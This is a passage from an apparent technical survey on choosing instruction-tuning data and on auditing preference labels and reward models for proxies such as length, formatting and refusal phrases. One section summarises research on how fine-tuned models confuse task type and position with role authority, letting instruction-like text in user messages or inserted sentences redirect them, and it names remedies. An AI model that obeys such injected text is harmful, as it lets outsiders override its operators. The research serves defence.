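Zhao and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was simply favouring long responses. LIMA's examples are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca examples, yet the models trained on the two sets wrote responses of similar length. With Mistral-7B, the researchers used prompts to make competing responses similar in length, and the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. People told to ignore length preferred the Llama model trained on the selected examples to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0 per cent of 425 judgements.

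The advantage mostly disappears on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1 per cent on four such benchmarks. Training it on the longest responses or on the top-scored examples raised the average by about one point, while training it on LIMA raised it to 55.9. The advantage was small even on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model trained on the longest responses won 3.16 per cent of the comparisons and the one trained on LIMA won 2.74 per cent, a difference of about three prompts.

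In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared several selection methods with random subsets, using four instruction datasets and a win rate that corrects for length. Choosing the longest responses did not consistently beat random selection on this test. Only DEITA, which combines a learned quality score with a check for variety, did. The rankings were also unstable. On one dataset, a method called Cherry was the best with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

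Length did better in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which used two pools, of more than a million and about 440,000 examples. Most methods in which a model scores its own training data did not beat random selection by a significant margin. Filtering by length gave steadier results, including on a reasoning benchmark that doesn't reward long answers, and especially helped Llama-3-8B. Whether length is a useful proxy therefore depends on the pool and the model. It remains a common baseline, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) calls it "an intuitive proxy for data quality".

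### Better examples or more text to learn from

A thousand long responses contain more text than a thousand short ones, so part of the gain could come from quantity. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, controlled for this by sorting examples by each of four metrics and cutting each sorted list into three bins with equal numbers of tokens. They then fine-tuned two models on every bin from two datasets, 48 runs in all. The *response ratio*, the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, was the most reliable guide to low loss on held-out examples. Scores from a language-model judge separated the bins much less clearly.

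A second metric, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, was partly a proxy for response ratio. In one dataset, 48.7 per cent of the examples with the highest response ratios were also in the top bin for similarity, and that bin did well. In the other, FLAN, 49.2 per cent of the highest-ratio examples were in the middle bin, which did best. When Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the high-similarity examples instead barely changed the results for response ratio.

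The response ratio may itself be a proxy for the number of response tokens. Most of the learning signal comes from predicting the response, and bins with equal total tokens contain different numbers of response tokens. A million tokens at a ratio of 1 include 500,000 response tokens, while a million at a ratio of 0.1 include only about 91,000. Matching the bins on response tokens would show whether high-ratio examples are better or just contain more to learn from. *MADS* (2026) uses a random set with the same distribution of instruction lengths as its selected set as a similar control for its own selection method.

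### Scores that favour one kind of data

Another common metric, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), is the model's average loss on a response given the instruction, divided by its average loss on the response alone. If the instruction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.8, the score is 0.9. Developers keep high-scoring examples on the theory that difficult examples teach more. But an answer unrelated to the question would also score close to 1. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, found that more difficult examples tended to be less helpful to a model on related instructions when included in the prompt.

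In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such scores by selecting 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and training Llama 2 7B on them. AlpacaEval uses a model to judge open-ended responses, while SQuAD requires short answers from a passage.

| How the examples were selected | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
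| At random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 5.6 | 80.3 | 36.6 |
| Highest IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Most similar to examples of the target tasks | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |

A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen IFD, which had the worst average of the four. Ivison and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data's sources. The loss and IFD scores each favoured one source, either ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, or FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. They pair IFD with FLAN, but they also explain its high AlpacaEval score by saying that training on GPT-written text helps on that benchmark, which only makes sense if IFD favoured ShareGPT.

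Selecting by similarity to target examples worked best, but the results depend on the choice of targets. In a test with a different data pool and Llama 3.1 8B, Ivison and colleagues used only hard chat prompts as targets. Compared with balanced random selection, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 72.4 to 84.5 but lowered the average score from 74.7 to 67.3.

Scoring data can also cost more than it saves in training. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring all of Alpaca with Cherry, which uses IFD, costs about $111 in computing time, while training on the whole dataset costs about $16.

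### Selecting by source model

Developers often have the strongest available model write all the responses. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice with 20 models as teachers and five small base models as students. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version. Students also learned more from teachers in their own model family. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small student may not learn much from a response that is too unlike what it would write itself.

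In a test of seven teacher models, a 4-billion-parameter student did worst with GPT-4 as its teacher. It averaged 5.7 per cent on two chat benchmarks, against 16.2 per cent with Qwen2.5 72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks' judges penalized GPT-4's shorter style. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also came last on the one score that corrects for length.

Choosing among one teacher's responses mattered less. Gemma 2 9B wrote five responses to each instruction, and a reward model scored them. Training the same student on the highest-scored responses gave an average of 13.9, compared with 13.8 for an ordinary sample and 12.0 for the lowest-scored responses. In this experiment, the reward model was more useful for avoiding bad examples than for finding excellent ones.

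### Copying style and copying facts

In 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 81 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training. A second response sampled from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time.

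Factual accuracy fell, with the 7B model's score on Natural Questions dropping from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training instead on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT raised the score to 22. Any conversation with ChatGPT shows its style, but few contain the facts a test covers. Copying the style still had some value, since the imitation models also produced less toxic text.

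Later results make it harder to separate style from substance. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite their 1,000 long responses to improve structure and detail, and the model trained on them reached 56.4 per cent on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, slightly above LIMA. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) studied a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The trained model used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as R1 did, and the paper suggests that this style of reasoning is itself more effective. Word counts aren't enough to show that, because R1's solutions may also contain better steps. Training a model on the same solutions rewritten in a flat style, with every step kept, would test whether the style itself helps.

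Copied style is regular enough to be evidence of a model's origins. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) treats shared vocabulary and response templates as signs that one model learned from another.

### Task type and position instead of role

The selection of examples can also hide a proxy, even when every response is correct. Chat systems combine text from several roles into one prompt. In the simplest case, a *system* message contains the instruction and a *user* message contains data to process. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 such examples. In one, the instruction is to classify a question as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

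The researchers swapped the contents of the two messages to see what the model had learned. If it recognized roles, it should have followed the other text after the swap, but its output stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected much of this. On four test sets where user messages contained text that looked like an instruction, average accuracy rose from about 61 to 89 per cent.

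The new model used a different shortcut, treating an instruction's closeness to the start of the input as a sign of authority. When the researchers put harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, accuracy on a yes-or-no task fell from 100 per cent to below 50. Adding similar sentences after the instruction reduced accuracy much less. To separate the effect of distance from that of wording, they inserted blank text in one test and changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place in another. In both tests, performance fell as the instruction moved further from the start.

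Developers can add examples to counter each shortcut they find, but Wang and colleagues argue that new shortcuts will keep appearing. They propose strengthening a cue that always marks the boundary between roles. Their method leaves a gap in the position numbers between the two roles' messages and keeps the order within each message. With a gap of 512, a user message that would have started at position 9 starts at 521.

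On the original data, the gap alone raised average accuracy from about 61 to 70 per cent, a much smaller gain than the swapped examples produced. In the tests of position, the gap combined with the swapped examples outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and extra examples with inserted sentences. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 96 or 97 per cent, against 98 without the gap. The results support using both remedies, since the swapped examples break a known shortcut and the gap gives the model a better cue to learn.

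### Imitation compared with contrast

Instruction tuning has a target that training can reach because, as Le Roux and colleagues point out, its objective is highest when the model reproduces the distribution of the kept examples. Subtracting the log-probability of bad examples removes this maximum, so the objective can keep growing as their probability approaches zero.

DPO can amplify a proxy more than training a model to imitate the chosen answers does. Suppose a model writes bulleted lists in 20 per cent of its answers. A developer collects pairs of equally good answers, one with a list and one without, and labellers choose the list 60 per cent of the time. A model trained to imitate the chosen answers will write lists 60 per cent of the time. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the model's original odds of writing a list by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}=1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises the share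 to 94 per cent.

Training on the contrast between responses can therefore push a model beyond its examples, for better, as with the gains from weak pairs, or for worse, as with the 81 bold headings. Imitation usually can't do this, and when Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to imitate its own responses, its benchmark average fell from 63.9 to 62.7. Imitation can still exceed its examples on new prompts, though, since their model that imitated responses with nine headings wrote about 25.

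A model trained to imitate the selected responses learns whatever they have in common, including features that played no part in their selection. Training on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, as DPO does, largely avoids this. If both responses in every pair come from ChatGPT and use lists equally often, DPO should do little to change how often the model uses lists, whereas imitating the chosen responses teaches the model to use lists as often as ChatGPT does.

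Repeated selection can also strengthen a bias beyond what a single round of imitation would produce. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions and shows that this approximates reinforcement learning with correctness as the reward. Suppose a developer repeats this kind of procedure with a filter that is twice as likely to keep an answer if it contains a list. Each round doubles the odds of a list, so over four rounds the share of answers with lists rises from 20 per cent to 33, 50, 67 and then 80 per cent, even though each round only trains the model to imitate the selected answers.

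## Auditing the pairs before training

A developer can look for proxies in preference pairs before training on them. This requires the pairs, a record of how the developer made them, and a few people who can judge responses by the intended criterion.

### Writing down the rule

The audit starts on paper, with the intended criterion, the labelling rule, and every step that handles the chosen and rejected responses differently. A useful test is whether a step would do the same thing if the two responses changed places. In the document example, suppose the developer also tidied up the answers:

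| Step | Answer marked chosen | Answer marked rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Excerpt | Whole document |
| Model and sampling settings | Same | Same |
| Answers over 300 words | Replaced with a new attempt | Kept |
| Openings such as "According to the text" | Deleted | Kept |

The first row contains the known proxy. In the last two rows, length and a stock phrase track the label, and the developer can remove both problems by treating the two sides of each pair the same way.

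In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built safety labels that anyone can recompute. For each response, a language model fills in a ten-entry form, with entries such as the prompt's topic, whether it asks for a specific method, and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules turn the form into one of five verdicts, and the response with the better verdict becomes the chosen response.

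In an earlier version, the model described the prompt separately for each response, so it could decide that the same prompt asked for instructions when it assessed one response in a pair but not the other. The later version describes each prompt once. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model with DPO on 465 pairs, once with each version's labels. With labels from the shared descriptions, the trained model's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 2.99 percentage points lower, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. They call the comparison exploratory.

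A reproducible label can still be wrong. One of the rules labels any informative answer "harmful compliance" if the topic is sensitive and the prompt asks how to do something. If the model classifies "How do I clean up an acid spill in a school lab?" under chemistry and biology, one of the sensitive topics, a useful answer gets the worst verdict and a refusal gets the second best. Because the rule is written down, a reader can find this conflict pair without looking at any data.

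The written record should also count what each step discards. The model filled in the form properly for 192 of 200 test prompts, and all eight failures were harmful prompts about self-harm. A prompt without a valid form yields no pairs, so the training data would lose examples about self-harm.

### Guessing the label from too little information

A *trivial predictor* guesses the label from information that shouldn't be enough to judge the criterion. Useful ones use only the lengths of the two responses, only their counts of headings and lists, only their sources, or only their text without the prompt. For the first three, a logistic regression on the difference between the responses is enough. The developer shuffles the order of the responses, tests the predictor on prompts it wasn't trained on, and repeats the process with scrambled labels to estimate chance performance.

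In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such predictors on EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models. The scores below are a form of F1, on which guessing gets about 50.

| What the predictor sees | All 1,625 pairs | 552 pairs where the usual loser won |
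|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Names of the two models | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Text (fine-tuned 7B judge) | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Text, video and audio (fine-tuned 7B judge) | 66.8 | 27.5 |

A regression that did not use the text of the descriptions did about as well as a language model given both the descriptions and the clip. The judges did not receive the models' names but could infer them from the writing, since a simple classifier based on word counts identified which model wrote a description 99.5 per cent of the time. Some models' descriptions won 79 per cent of their comparisons, while others won 32 per cent.

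The last column covers pairs in which the person preferred the description from the model that usually loses. Most of the trained judges did far worse than guessing on these pairs. Part of the drop comes from how the pairs were selected, because only one person labelled each pair and a slip can put a pair in this group. If the usual winner's description is really better in 75 per cent of pairs and people slip at random in 20 per cent, the label goes against the usual winner in 35 per cent of pairs, close to the 34 per cent in EmoPrefer. A perfect judge would then match only 57 per cent of those labels. That is still far above the scores in the table, so slips alone don't explain the low scores.

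When a fixed rule sets the label by source, the source always predicts the label, so testing that prediction is pointless. The developer needs to know how well the *text* reveals the source. By the earlier calculation, a trace of the source in the text outweighs support once it identifies the excerpt answer in more than 80 per cent of pairs.

### Reading a high score

A high score for a trivial predictor is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the labels follow a proxy, because quality is often visible in the response alone. A reader doesn't need to see the question to reject an answer that contradicts itself or breaks off mid-sentence.

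The prompt may do little to help predict preference labels, even when labellers used it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted labels in preference datasets from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text. Including the prompt did not improve the predictions. They suggest that responses often reveal the prompt, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where the prompt would probably matter more.

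Some methods treat everything independent of the prompt as a shortcut. This is a problem because clear writing is also independent of the prompt, and most developers want a reward model to value it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, then uses the decoder's errors to steer a reward model towards information that depends on the prompt. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent, so it can be useful despite this problem.

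It is better to compare a classifier's accuracy with how well the intended criterion predicts the labels. In the document example, support agrees with the label in 80 per cent of pairs, so no predictor that relies on support alone can do better than that. If a classifier that sees only the two answers reaches 90 per cent, it must be using something other than support.

A low score is limited evidence that the pairs contain no proxy, because each predictor tests only the features it receives. Wang and colleagues matched lengths and removed formatting artefacts in their safety pairs, but did not find the cue that made the responses so easy to tell apart. The developer should also break scores down by type of prompt, since an average can hide a cue, as with the headings in maths answers and essays.

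### Training on half of each response

A related check is to truncate the responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of every response in three public datasets, trained reward models from Gemma 2B on the truncated data, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
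| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

Models trained on only the first half of each response did about as well as those trained on full responses, and did better on the RLHFlow data. DPO gave a similar result. On a length-corrected test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.5 per cent of comparisons before training, 24.9 per cent after training on full Skywork responses and 25.2 per cent after training on the first halves. After training on only the first quarter, it won 21.1 per cent, slightly less than before training.

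The result means that most of what these reward models learn from the labels can be learned from the beginnings of responses. The labellers may still have read the full responses and judged them correctly, since many good answers state their conclusion at once and a refusal is usually clear from its first few words.

Length also remains a possible cue in the experiment. Every response lost the same fraction of its text, so a response that was twice as long as the other in its pair stayed twice as long. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove that cue, at least for pairs in which both reach the limit.

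Similar overall scores can hide large changes in individual categories. On the Skywork data, keeping only 40 per cent of each response raised the reasoning score from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent but lowered the chat score from 80.7 to 70.4. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve metrics while moving models further from what people value.

Suppose two answers about a contract both begin "The notice period is 60 days", but one then invents a penalty for late notice. A reward model trained only on the first halves of answers would learn nothing from this pair, because the first halves are identical. Its score on a benchmark with few such pairs would barely drop. An auditor who finds that the first sentence predicts most labels should therefore collect pairs whose decisive error comes late and check that their labels are correct.

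### Relabelling a blind sample

People who can judge the criterion have to relabel a random sample to check whether the labels are right, because no predictor can establish this. In the document example, they see the question, the whole document and both answers in random order, but not the original label or the source of either answer. They can also declare a tie, since pairs of equal merit can strengthen a proxy too.

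Suppose they relabel 200 of the 1,000 pairs and agree with the original label in 160. The agreement rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx\pm\,5.5\text{ percentage points}$$

Very different labels can produce the same figure, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The table compares three sets of original labels for the same 200 pairs, 40 of which are conflict pairs.

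| Who set the original labels | Agreement, all 200 pairs | Agreement, 160 other pairs | Agreement, 40 conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller who slips at random | 160 (80%) | 128 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Labeller who likes the style of excerpt answers | 160 (80%) | 144 (90%) | 16 (40%) |
| Excerpt rule | 160 (80%) | 160 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

By definition, the excerpt rule fails on every conflict pair. So for a fixed rule, relabelling shows how many conflict pairs there are and what they look like. If most involve contracts with appendices, the developer can drop those contracts or label them by hand.

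For labels from a person or a model judge, the main result is the share of conflict pairs on which the label favours the criterion. In the two-feature calculation, the reward follows the proxy on these pairs unless that share is more than half. The second labeller in the table falls short at 40 per cent, but with only 40 pairs the interval is about 15 points either way, so the true share could be above half.

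Narrowing that interval takes more conflict pairs, which are hard to find because someone has to judge each pair to identify them. A rough model judge can help choose which pairs to relabel. Suppose it flags 300 of the 1,000 pairs as suspicious, including 150 of the 200 conflict pairs. Relabelling 100 flagged pairs then turns up about 50 conflict pairs, compared with about 20 in a random 100 from the full set. The developer still needs to relabel some unflagged pairs, and has to weight the two groups by size when estimating how common conflict pairs are.

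Relabellers make mistakes too. If they mislabel one pair in ten at random, their agreement with the excerpt labels falls to 74 per cent, and about 31 per cent of the apparent conflict pairs are their own errors. A second person should therefore check the disagreements and some of the agreements, since checking only one kind would bias the estimate.

The new labels also help explain why a trivial predictor, such as answer length, succeeds. Suppose the shorter answer is chosen in 70 per cent of all pairs. If shortness matters only because supported answers tend to be short, the shorter answer should usually be rejected in the conflict pairs, where the chosen answer is the worse-supported one. If the chosen answer is usually shorter there too, length is tracking the source of the original labels rather than support.

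### UNMASK

So far, the developer has had to suspect a feature before testing it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model propose the features and a program test them:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as a check for more than three bullet points.
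2. The program runs each line on the examples that inspired it. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that does not.
3. The program merges patterns that have similar descriptions and pick out largely the same examples.
4. It tests the remaining patterns for an association with the label on 70 per cent of the data, with a correction for the number of tests. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
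5. It repeats the test on the other 30 per cent, discards patterns that fail, and keeps the best of each group that tends to occur together.

Hiding the labels in the first step matters because a model given them can invent a plausible reason why a response won. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the number of proposals fell from 625 to 172 before the statistical tests, and UNMASK kept the top ten.

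If there is a trained classifier, UNMASK then edits each pattern out of the text and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava skipped this step for RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for reward models, so the results below describe its labels and not any model trained on them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the stated outcome with and without the feature.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Feature of the response | Outcome | Odds ratio |
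|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, where the prompt concerns personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

The paper's main text gives the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its full list ties the figure to prompts about personal information. In the held-out data, the proportion of responses with that feature that were chosen was 1.00 to two decimal places. If there were no exceptions, the plain odds ratio would be infinite, so 161 probably reflects a small correction that avoids dividing by zero. A few more examples could change the figure a lot.

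A feature can have a sizeable odds ratio even when responses with it are rejected more often than chosen. Factuality responses with headings were chosen 47 per cent of the time, compared with an implied rate of about 24 per cent for those without.

In the part that tests precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Either those labels have no simple surface cue, or they have one that a line of code can't express. UNMASK would miss cues of the second kind, such as a shift in tone or a weak argument.

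### Describing what the labels reward

Other methods describe features in words, which allows them to cover tone and content. Movva and colleagues take the difference between the embeddings of the two responses and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds this difference from a few active features. They use 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. A language model is shown five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature, and a second model checks the name on other pairs. A regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

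These features recovered about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

In votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusing the request with a win rate 31 points lower. In most of the pairs where the refusal feature was strong, a justified refusal of a toxic request lost to an unsafe answer, a preference that developers of a safe assistant would not want a reward model to learn. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs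 where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model, which scored 46.2 per cent on safety and about the same as before on the other parts.

In another dataset, Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the gap. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

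The autoencoder's features also show how the two responses tend to differ before anyone has labelled the pairs. If the two responses in every pair are equally formal, labelling them won't reveal whether people prefer formality.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) recovers written principles from the labels. A language model reads a pair and its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often choosing by that principle matches the labels. The principles that match most often form a short "constitution".

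Findeis and colleagues tested whether these principles came from the data or from the model's own preferences by reversing every label in a dataset of 648 pairs and deriving a constitution from half of the pairs. A model following this constitution agreed with 61 per cent of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 34 per cent for a model without it. They then used the method to look for biases. Choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena labels to which that principle applied, and choosing the one with a numbered list matched about 73 per cent in AlpacaEval.

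The two methods find different preferences. Movva and colleagues report that theirs found more than 1.5 times as many significant ones, including the votes against refusals, which the written principles did not include. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and that a good fit does not show that annotators had those principles in mind.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, explain why the cause of a choice is hard to identify. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard preference model rules out alphabetical order as the cause. Their method prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option and condenses these into named dimensions. For responses by language models, 15 such dimensions covered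 only about 6 per cent of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for moral dilemmas, films and wines. A short list of named features can therefore leave most of the differences between responses unexamined.

### Predictive features that belong to the criterion

All these searches find features that predict the label, but a predictive feature isn't necessarily spurious. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on film reviews labelled positive or negative, it picked out words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Those words predict the label because they express the opinion it records. Similarly, when someone asks for a stranger's home address, the safety label is usually meant to reward refusing. A refusal phrase becomes a proxy only if the labels also favour it when the request is harmless.

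To decide which case applies, the auditor goes back to the relabelled pairs. Suppose a search of the document pairs finds that the chosen answer usually cites fewer clauses. The auditor collects pairs in which the answer with fewer citations is the worse-supported one and checks their original labels. If the better-supported answer was chosen in most of them, citing fewer clauses is probably a harmless correlate. If the answer with fewer citations was chosen in most of them, citing fewer clauses is either a proxy itself or a trace of another proxy, such as the excerpt. Finding out whether a model would come to rely on it takes a separate test, in which a trained reward model scores counterfactual edits.

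## Auditing the trained reward

An auditor has to examine a reward model's scores to find out what it has learned. A feature can predict the label in the pairs without affecting those scores, and the model can pick up a feature that nobody thought to check.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct method is to make a counterfactual edit and score the response before and after it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure the result in two ways. Let $m=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ be the margin by which the chosen response leads, and let $m'$ be the margin after someone edits the chosen response. Then

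$$\Delta=|m-m'|,\qquad F=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m'<0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average of $\Delta$ is the typical change in margin, and the average of $F$ is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one after the edit.

Both formulas need a small change for an audit. The absolute value hides whether the feature raises or lowers the reward, so it is better to keep the sign. $F$ also counts pairs that the reward model already ranked against the label, so flips should be counted only among pairs that start with a positive margin.

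Suppose an auditor takes four chosen answers that contain a bulleted list and turns each list into prose with the same content.

| Pair | Margin with the list | Margin as prose | Change | Preference flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | No |
| B | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| D | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 | No, already against the label |

The list is worth 0.75 points on average, and removing it flips two of the three pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly.

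The share of flips depends on how close the pairs were before the edit. If every margin had been five points, the same edit would have flipped none. The reward for lists would still matter, because with $\beta=0.1$ a bonus of 0.75 points multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800. The change in margin is therefore more important than the share of flips if the reward will train a policy. Reward models also use different scales, so comparing them requires dividing each change by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

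In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest why a reward model had scored one response above another, then tested each suggestion with two edits. If the suggestion is right, adding the feature to the lower-scored response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower that one's. For one public reward model, only 35.6 per cent of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. About 25 per cent would pass by chance if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score. The researchers also trained an explainer on the results of earlier edits, and 48.4 per cent of its suggestions passed.

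### A case where the substance cannot change

Computer code is unusually well suited to this kind of audit because adding comments does not change what a program does. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) gave a public reward model pairs of solutions to short programming problems. In each pair, one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed, and only one had explanatory comments. The reward model preferred the working solution 61.5 per cent of the time when that solution had the comments, but only 50.7 per cent when the broken one did.

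On the log-odds scale, these rates are 0.47 and 0.03. If the two influences add up, correctness contributes about 0.25 and comments about 0.22. The reward model therefore gave almost as much weight to the comments as to whether the code worked.

Comments make code easier to read, so they are a proxy only if the criterion is whether the code works. The result also applies to only one way of writing comments. Weon and Kang tried a statistical correction for the reward model's response to format on three new kinds of edit. It overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and made the third worse. An auditor should therefore test several versions of the same feature before concluding that a reward model ignores it.

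### When an edit changes more than intended

Most features of ordinary prose are harder to isolate. For example, shortening "45 days, under clause 7 and Schedule 2" to "45 days" also removes the evidence, so a drop in the reward model's score could be due to either the shorter length or the missing evidence.

Language models also make changes that nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30 per cent of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it didn't. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as though starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

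Their remedy is to rewrite the response twice. GPT-4o rewrites the rewritten review so that it starts with a vowel again, and the comparison leaves out the original. For a response $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$r\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the feature and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. Both texts now have correct spelling. In the example, both score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites for the same reason.

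The method gives the right answer on average if side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos plausibly satisfies the first condition, but changing length often doesn't. A model that shortens an answer may drop a fact, and one that lengthens it may add a fact. The difference between the two rewrites then includes the value of those facts, and a third rewrite would not remove it. Someone has to read a sample of the edited pairs to check that only the intended feature changed.

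Reber and colleagues compared the correction with the simpler method of subtracting the average score of short responses from that of long ones. Across several leading reward models, the simpler method gave much larger effects for length, and they suggest that what people call length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. This fits with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models modestly preferred longer rewrites. Even that modest preference was a fault, because people usually preferred the shorter version.

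Double rewriting is also affordable, since both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60 in total. An auditor can test the procedure by applying it to a feature with a known effect, as Reber and colleagues did with the vowels.

### Feature imprint

Editing one feature at a time becomes slow when there are many candidates. A regression can screen them all at once, using responses that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call the result a *feature imprint*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each response in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features, then fitted

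$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau \beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

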